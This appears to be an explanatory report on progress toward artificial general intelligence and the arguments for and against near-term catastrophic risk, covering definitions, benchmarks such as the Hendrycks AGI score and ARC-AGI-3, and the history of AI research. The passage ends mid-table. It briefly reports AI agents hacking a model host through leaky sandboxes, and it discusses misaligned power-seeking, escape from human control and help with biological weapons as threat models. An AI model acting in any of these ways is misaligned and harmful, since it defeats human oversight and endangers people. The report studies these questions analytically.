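# How far artificial general intelligence has come, and why some researchers think its near-term risk is small

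## What do general intelligence, near term and catastrophic risk mean in this debate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Researchers disagree about how close the companies are and, separately, about whether success would be dangerous. People often treat these two disagreements as one, partly because the main terms have more than one meaning.

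### Narrow and general AI

For decades, working AI systems were narrow, meaning each did one kind of thing. The expert systems of the late twentieth century applied knowledge taken from human specialists and were useless outside that specialty. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could play only chess. AlphaGo defeated the best players of Go, a more complex game, between 2015 and 2017. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how, after such wins, people tended to stop counting the skill as a sign of real intelligence and point to something machines still lacked. A general AI, by contrast, could move between subjects and learn new ones, as a person does.

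The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997). Gubrud warned that fully automated arms production would reward whichever country started arming first, and so push evenly matched rivals towards conflict. By AGI he meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. He mainly feared hostile nations with machines that obeyed them, which is not the main fear in the debate today.

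Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and it was invented again around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he avoided the rival term "strong AI" because it implied that existing systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

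Definitions of AGI have since changed. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine that learned nothing after training might meet OpenAI's definition but not the older one. The wording also matters financially, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gives it special access to the company's technology until OpenAI reaches AGI. Since October 2025, an independent panel of experts has had to verify any announcement that OpenAI has done so, Scientific American reports.

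A superintelligence is an AI that goes beyond AGI and is far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. Some researchers use a higher standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare a superintelligence with large organizations of people rather than with individuals.

### From predicting text to acting

Most of the argument today concerns large language models. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Developers first train the network on an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An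 algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce this error. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. For mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers, they use reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely in future, so nobody has to show the model the right method.

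A model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness, the software around it, turns it into an agent. To repair a faulty program, for example, the harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model proposes a change, the harness makes it and runs the tests, and the model reads the failures and tries again. The harness also stores notes, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works and it can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, because the same model seems more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. The harness also matters for safety, since it determines which files, accounts and machines the model can reach.

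### The argument for near-term danger

The case for an AI catastrophe within a few years has four steps.

1. AGI comes soon.
2. Its abilities then grow fast, or people give it great power.
3. Its aims conflict with ours.
4. It can do catastrophic harm before people stop it.

Fast growth in the second step usually means recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The other route is for companies and governments to put capable systems in charge of more and more. The third step concerns misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It leads to the fourth because power helps with almost any aim, so a capable system with the wrong aims may have a reason to seek power.

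The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith developed a well-known version of this reasoning that assumes something weaker than AGI. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), his argument requires systems that outperform the best humans at *some* tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion, and that understand what gaining power would achieve. Someone who rejects this premise therefore has to show that AI will lack an ability the danger depends on, and an inability to do housework, for example, would not be enough. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the core argument does not depend on such systems arriving within any particular period, so the claim that they will arrive soon needs its own evidence.

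All four steps have to hold, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of their probabilities, with each step estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. Four steps at 50% each give about 6%, and four at 90% each give about 66%. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so a person who puts any single step at 1% should put the whole argument at 1% or less. Sceptics can therefore agree that the risk is small while disagreeing about nearly everything else, including which step is unlikely.

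In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity could survive: science hits a barrier, people ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. Any one of these would be enough, but they warn that the protections may share weaknesses. For example, a race between companies could make a ban less likely and also leave less time to check what the systems do.

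The main sceptics break the chain in different places.

- Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies the first step and the last two: he regards large language models as a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, and he considers misbehaving agents a preventable engineering fault.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long denied that language models alone lead to AGI, and he rejects the last two steps at least in their extreme form, that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030.
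- The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny the second: in Genewein and colleagues' summary of their view, even AGI may prove a "normal technology", no bigger in its effects than the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt.

LeCun also disputes part of the second step. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that current AI replays knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because much of AI research is mathematics and software.

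LeCun's view of the last two steps was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed. If he is right, the episode is weak evidence for the third step. It gives more reason for concern about the fourth, which depends on whether the people in charge will actually build sandboxes that hold.

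### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

In this report, a catastrophe means human extinction, mass death, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Writers define the term differently, which affects their conclusions about risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. They count only the first three as a failure to survive. Permanent and fairly gentle rule by machines would therefore count as survival under their definition, although this report would call it a catastrophe.

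The four steps also assume one kind of disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, typically an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken economic and political structures until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. The accumulative kind does not require a sudden leap in ability. It is also hard to capture in a forecast for a fixed period, because the damage could begin within that period and the collapse could come long after it.

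Deliberate misuse also doesn't require every step on the list. When a person wants to spread a disease, the third step is unnecessary because the hostile aim is the person's, and the AI only has to be a competent helper. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A sceptic who believes only that machines will have no harmful aims of their own has not answered this worry.

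"Near term" means roughly the five years after 2026. Much of the public argument uses a slightly shorter period. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, drew attention in September 2026 by saying that employees of those companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other claims that sound like part of the same dispute cover much longer periods. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less", so it could arrive after the near term ends. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a period of a few thousand years. Their estimate of P(doom), the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity, could be high even if the risk before 2032 were tiny.

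### Three claims about safety

Sceptics of near-term risk may mean that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, that AI is unlikely to cause one in the next few years, or that it never will. The third claim implies the other two, and the second nearly implies the first. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, yet people regularly offer evidence for the first as if it supported the third.

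There is direct evidence for the first claim, but it goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, based on research published before December 2025. They also reported that most experts thought AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days. Later in 2026, Genewein and colleagues cited AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Rewriting software is far from escaping control, and the February judgement about control may still be correct, but it was about models that newer ones have since replaced.

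The second claim requires a forecast, and Bengio and colleagues do not give a confident one in the same survey. They find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A sceptic has to argue either that progress will slow or that fast progress would not be dangerous.

The third claim is the hardest to defend, and doubts about language models do little to support it. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied that the current approach does not lead to general AI. Another named the assumption that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. They could both be right. LeCun, for example, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is taking a different approach by building systems with "world models" that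 predict the results of actions. If language models don't lead to general AI but his alternative does, the first step of the argument still holds, and his confidence has to rest on the later steps.

People can doubt AI's progress without believing it is safe. Marcus, for example, thinks the technology is overrated but wants governments to regulate it more strictly. In September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told the television presenter, who had interviewed Coxon, that he need not worry about human extinction within five years. In the same article he describes AI as already harmful and the source of many real risks, and complains that talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. A few weeks later he warned that AI would lead to deaths and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert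 Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. The two statements are consistent because loss of life is a much smaller claim than catastrophe.

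## How can progress towards general intelligence be measured?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society (2026) noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man named a definition or a test. No test of AGI is generally accepted. Many older proposals require a single feat. For example, a machine passes Alan Turing's imitation game if it converses as a person would. More recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Tests like these might show whether a machine has reached AGI, but they show little about how far away other machines are. Tracking progress requires a scale, and researchers disagree about whether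 it should measure what a system can do or how well it learns.

### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general scale in 2007. An agent interacts with an environment, which can be anything that answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. The agent is intelligent to the extent that it collects reward across all environments. Its score is

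Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning its complete rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, on average, in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. It is low for an environment with simple rules and high for a complicated one.
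- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it can only do well by learning. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, would score almost nothing. Progress on this scale means earning more reward in more environments, and human-level performance is not a special threshold. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the best possible score by definition. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, updates the probability of each after every observation, and picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward.

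Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, mainly because there is no general way to compute K. The sum's infinitely many terms are a smaller obstacle, since the later ones are tiny. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher would have to run every shorter program and check that none of them reproduces the environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. A researcher can therefore find a short program, which puts an upper limit on K, but can't in general know that no shorter one exists.

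K also depends on the programming language, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. Theorists usually dismiss this dependence because a fixed-length interpreter can translate any language into any other, but an interpreter of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. Genewein and colleagues also mention a more basic criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds is not what makes a machine useful or powerful in this one. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a related, practical measure that tests agents in a sample of automatically generated environments. Genewein and colleagues use the formula only as a guide to what "more general" means, and they set the threshold for AGI by comparison with the median person.

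They caution against ranking today's models this way. AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training method together, not with the finished model, which has already done most of its learning.

### How efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that ordinary benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without giving a system any general ability to reason (summarized in Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

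In Chollet's view, progress towards general intelligence means needing less experience to learn each new skill. If two systems play an unfamiliar video game equally well, one after ten minutes of practice and the other after ten thousand hours, a test of skill would score them equally, but Chollet would call the faster learner far more intelligent. Much of its advantage would disappear if its programmers had built in the rules of the game. A model that does better on law exams because its developers trained it on more law exams has not made progress by this measure.

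Chollet's definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing what a system started with, and nobody can list everything that a model trained on much of the internet already knows. Evaluators avoid this problem by inventing puzzles unlike anything in the training data, as in the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of Chollet's work. On the latest of these, ARC-AGI-3, Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That count starts when the game does, so it excludes the enormous amount of experience the model gained in training, which a strict reading of Chollet's definition would include. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, declined to call Astra AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 covers one specific part of intelligence, and that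 there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name.

### Using people as the ruler

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, takes a more practical approach. It separates performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, how many kinds of task it can do. AlphaGo ranks very high on performance and very low on generality. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for AGI corresponds to "Competent", one of the paper's five levels of performance, which a general system reaches by matching the median person on most mental tasks. The paper treats autonomy separately, defining it as the extent to which people let a system act without supervision. A system can make progress by getting better at tasks it already does or by doing more kinds of task, but someone still has to choose the tasks used to measure this.

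Burnell and colleagues addressed that problem in a 2026 framework that divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

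An evaluator gives the AI system a range of tasks for each faculty, preferably ones that developers have never seen. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into one score. If the system falls below the median in even one faculty, they expect it to struggle with some real-world work, however well it does in the others.

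The plan is sensible, but nobody has yet carried it out in full. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for three hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The rule about equal tools is also harder to apply than it seems. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

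Random variation also makes progress hard to measure, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test for this, Humanity's First Exam, with 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The prompts are simple, everyday questions, meant to test whether a model gets them right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This standard is strict, since a model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would answer all 544 correctly less than once in 200 attempts.

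### Ten abilities and one percentage

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, the best-known attempt to put a number on the distance to AGI. The paper's 33 co-signatories and lead writers include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who disagree about much else. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

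One proposed measure gives a system up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities, and a score of 100 means AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as finding typos, saying whether two made-up words rhyme, or recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day. The measure has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
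|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The score does not include economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Tests of how long a task a model can complete on its own are closer to measuring what employers would pay for.

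The 57% score is out of date. Several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, gives an idea of the progress. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The last gain was nine points in seven months, compared with an earlier average of about six points every seven months. But no score on Epoch's index corresponds to AGI, so nobody can convert these results into an updated percentage.

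### What a zero does to the average

GPT-5's total is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 80% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 80 + 0) ÷ 10, or 72%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. If the weakest score rises from zero to 1%, the arithmetic mean rises only to 72.1%, while the geometric mean rises to 52%.

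Which one is better depends on whether abilities can substitute for each other. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that they mostly can't, since people need working memory in order to reason and long-term memory in order to learn. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*: raise every score to the power *p*, take the ordinary mean, then raise the result to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1 this gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weakness even more. Fourati did not want to pick one setting, so he averaged the results over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-5 came out at 24% and GPT-4 at 7%. (He started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

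Some of Fourati's numbers depend on the value he substituted for zero. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he used one-millionth instead and got a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. One-thousandth would have given about 31%, and one-billionth about 8%. The 24% figure is less sensitive to this choice, because even a true zero would only reduce it to about 22%.

Fourati's measure is extremely sensitive to the weakest ability, though. A system with nine perfect scores and a zero would score 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but only about 38% on his. He also considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that improves only in long-term memory storage, from zero to 30%. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while its score on his measure would more than double, to roughly 55%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the memory grade, and graders could reasonably disagree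 about it. The notes that a harness saves between sessions give a model something like long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues would count them, while Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability.

Fourati defends the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 also scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support because the score depends on how hard the questions are. With easier puzzles, the two figures would not have matched.

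### Do the weights matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that ten points per ability is only one of many reasonable choices. The weights within abilities look odder. Planning gets one of the ten points for reasoning, the same as the speed at which a system can move a mouse pointer. Someone worried about machines that pursue goals over months would be unlikely to weigh those two equally.

Different weights would change the result considerably. GPT-5 would have scored 74% if knowledge, language and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest, and just under 50% if those three counted for 5% each. But GPT-5 at least equalled GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights could put the older model ahead. No set that gives any weight to long-term memory storage could bring GPT-5 to 100% either. The objection therefore casts much more doubt on the exact percentage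 than on the claims that GPT-5 was a large advance and that it fell short of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile next to the total for much the same reason.

### Do human tests work on machines?

Intelligence tests are useful for people partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models with results on five benchmarks.

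Taken at face value, that would make language models more "generally" intelligent than people. Krakauer gives more mundane reasons for the pattern. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, all of them learn from overlapping text, and companies work to raise their results on known benchmarks. The pattern may also be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models specialized in reasoning appeared. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac also found a common factor in a much larger study of 591 models, which Krakauer builds on. They concluded that the tests showed achievement, the machine equivalent of accumulated knowledge, and found little evidence that the models could handle new problems.

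GPT-5's profile combines perfect mathematics with an inability to store new memories. This combination would be a rare neurological case in an adult, but it was normal in machines in 2025. Testers therefore need to test each ability separately, because they can't infer one from another the way they could with a person.

Even then, a good result may not predict behaviour outside the test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a comparison between language models' results on human psychological questionnaires and their behaviour on matching tasks. The two rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. A test that works on people therefore needs fresh checking before anyone relies on it for machines. The memory and reasoning grades may still be right, because questionnaires about attitudes don't test ability. According to *Definitional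 alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also leaves unclear whether a success counts if the model needed careful prompting.

### How hard is the rest?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total score rose by about a point a month between the two models. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029.

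The table gives little reason to trust this line. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, and two of those three have little room left to improve. Long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. Points measure shares of a checklist, not amounts of work, so one engineering idea might fix all three quickly, or one of them might remain unsolved for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues said only that barriers such as continual learning and hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, made a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

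Carlsmith's argument for danger does not require full AGI, so a low score is poor evidence of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems, and one that can do all AI research without human help. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, which includes how willing it is to take risks and how well its values match people's. Their ten faculties cover only what a system can do, so even a perfect profile would not show whether the system is misaligned.

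## Before large language models, why did many researchers see little progress and little danger?

By 2016, AI researchers had been predicting human-level machines for sixty years, but their working programs could still do only narrow tasks. Many concluded that general intelligence was decades away and that they could put off dealing with its dangers. The evidence at the time supported the long timeline, but a long timeline alone did not justify the delay, because preparing for a distant danger may also take a long time.

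### Early promises

The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their two co-organizers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months. Early results were encouraging. The Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Minsky wrote that researchers would solve most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

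Many of these programs searched for solutions by trying the permitted steps from a starting point, then the steps that followed from those. With *b* options at each step and a solution *d* steps long, there are *b*^*d* sequences to consider. A puzzle with three options and five steps has only 243 sequences. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead means considering nearly three million billion. Programmers added rules of thumb to skip unpromising branches, but a rule that helped with one puzzle seldom helped with the next. The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" a central complaint in a 1973 review for Britain's Science Research Council, and British funding for AI collapsed.

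Language raised a different problem, because a program had to know about the things being discussed. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could obey typed instructions to move coloured blocks and answer questions about what it had done. This worked because its simulated world contained little except blocks, and Winograd had programmed in everything there was to know about them, which nobody could do for an ordinary kitchen. The expert systems of the 1980s avoided the difficulty by each covering a single specialty, where engineers could interview the specialists and write down their rules.

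When the market for expert systems collapsed too, most researchers settled into separate fields such as vision, speech and planning. This was sensible, since researchers could measure their progress on narrow problems, and the work led to useful products. But it left very few people working on general intelligence.

### The people who kept trying

In the 2000s those few researchers formed a small community, with a workshop in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. One group built cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for a whole mind, with parts for memory, decisions and learning. Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, is among the best known.

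Suppose Soar controls a simulated fighter pilot, and an unknown aircraft appears. Soar's working memory holds the current facts, such as the distance to the aircraft and the pilot's orders. Its long-term memory holds if-then rules. Every rule whose "if" part matches the facts takes effect. Some of these rules propose actions, such as intercepting the aircraft or staying on patrol, and others rank the proposals. If there is a clear winner, Soar carries it out and the cycle starts again. If there isn't, Soar has reached an impasse. It then treats the choice as a new problem, which it might solve by simulating both actions. In a step its designers called chunking, Soar saves the answer as a new rule so that the same impasse does not come up again.

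In a 1997 American military exercise, a version of Soar called TacAir-Soar flew simulated aircraft on hundreds of missions over two days. It relied on more than 5,000 rules, which its engineers had written largely from what pilots and other experts told them. Chunking made Soar faster at reaching conclusions that its rules already allowed, but it could not supply knowledge of a new subject. So although Soar's architecture was general, each system built with it was narrow. To run a hospital ward, TacAir-Soar would have needed thousands more hand-written rules, just as an expert system would.

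The other group started from mathematics. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is an exact account of perfect general intelligence, but nobody can run it. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and lets each run for *t* steps, so choosing one action takes roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps. With a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need 40,000 years per action, even if each program ran for a single step.

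Around 2010 Joel Veness, Hutter and two colleagues built a much rougher approximation. The same program learned to play tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man from experience, without being told the rules. It was general, but only on a very small scale, and it was far from being able to handle speech or photographs.

Neither group produced the large language model, whose basic network design came from Google researchers working on machine translation in 2017, but both had part of the idea. AIXI depends on prediction, and language models are trained to reduce a prediction error, −log *p*, which is also the length of the shortest code for the next piece of text under the model's predictions. The harness around a modern agent, which stores notes and runs a repeated cycle of choosing and acting, does some of what Soar's designers wanted an architecture to do.

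### Why Watson and AlphaGo changed few minds

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored each one with many methods, and combined the scores into an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. If the estimate was high enough, it pressed the buzzer. Its weakness showed when it answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities. Choosing among answers in a store of text is also very different from treating patients. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project to advise doctors, then dropped it.

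In *AGI Progress Report*, Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team, quotes IBM's 2011 publicity for Watson, which said the system would apply to "all sorts of applications in the world". Ng thinks Watson and AlphaGo both moved the field forward but also led some people to imagine stronger abilities than the systems had. He makes a similar point about language models, describing a year of exciting progress with them as one year of what may be a 50- or 100-year journey.

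AlphaGo had advantages that are rare outside games. The rules of Go are complete and fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result. A program can therefore play millions of practice games against itself at no risk. An employee who has to calm an angry customer, or decide which experiment is worth a year's work, has none of these advantages. Even people who expected AI to transform the world were unimpressed by its immediate uses. The research organization GovAI was founded around the time of AlphaGo with that expectation, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the best systems of the period as "more or less toys".

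In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero had already provided evidence of progress towards more general AI. It used a single learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules. Sceptics could reply that it needed a separate network for each game and 44 million practice games for chess alone. The finished systems were indeed narrow, but the learning method was more general. Developers now train language models partly with reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's.

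### The verdicts of the 2010s

The best-known official judgement came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a new panel of experts to assess the field every five years. AI100 succeeded a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Most members of the 2008–09 panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale.

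*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first AI100 report (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), reached a similar view. Its panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" because nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals, and nobody was likely to in the near future. Eric Horvitz, who conceived the study, quoted this finding on a slide about the "Rise of the Machines" in *100 year study on AI presentation 12 2016* (2016). According to GeekWire, the panel also warned that fear and suspicion of AI would get in the way of making it safe and reliable.

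*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the report behind this finding covered only eight areas of city life, such as transport, health care and entertainment. The report did not study what would happen if machines became more capable than people. A press article reposted on the website gotcha! included two reactions. The physicist Max Tegmark thought the panel had been too quick to dismiss the risk from unforeseen shifts in technology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had just started a centre for research on AI safety, agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the panel was too optimistic.

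Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was on the panel. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his main objection, that stories of dangerous machines confuse intelligence with autonomy. A chess program may beat every human, but it doesn't decide to play. In 2016 Etzioni surveyed the Fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers whom the society has honoured. He gave them the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies, from 41% of those he asked.

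| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
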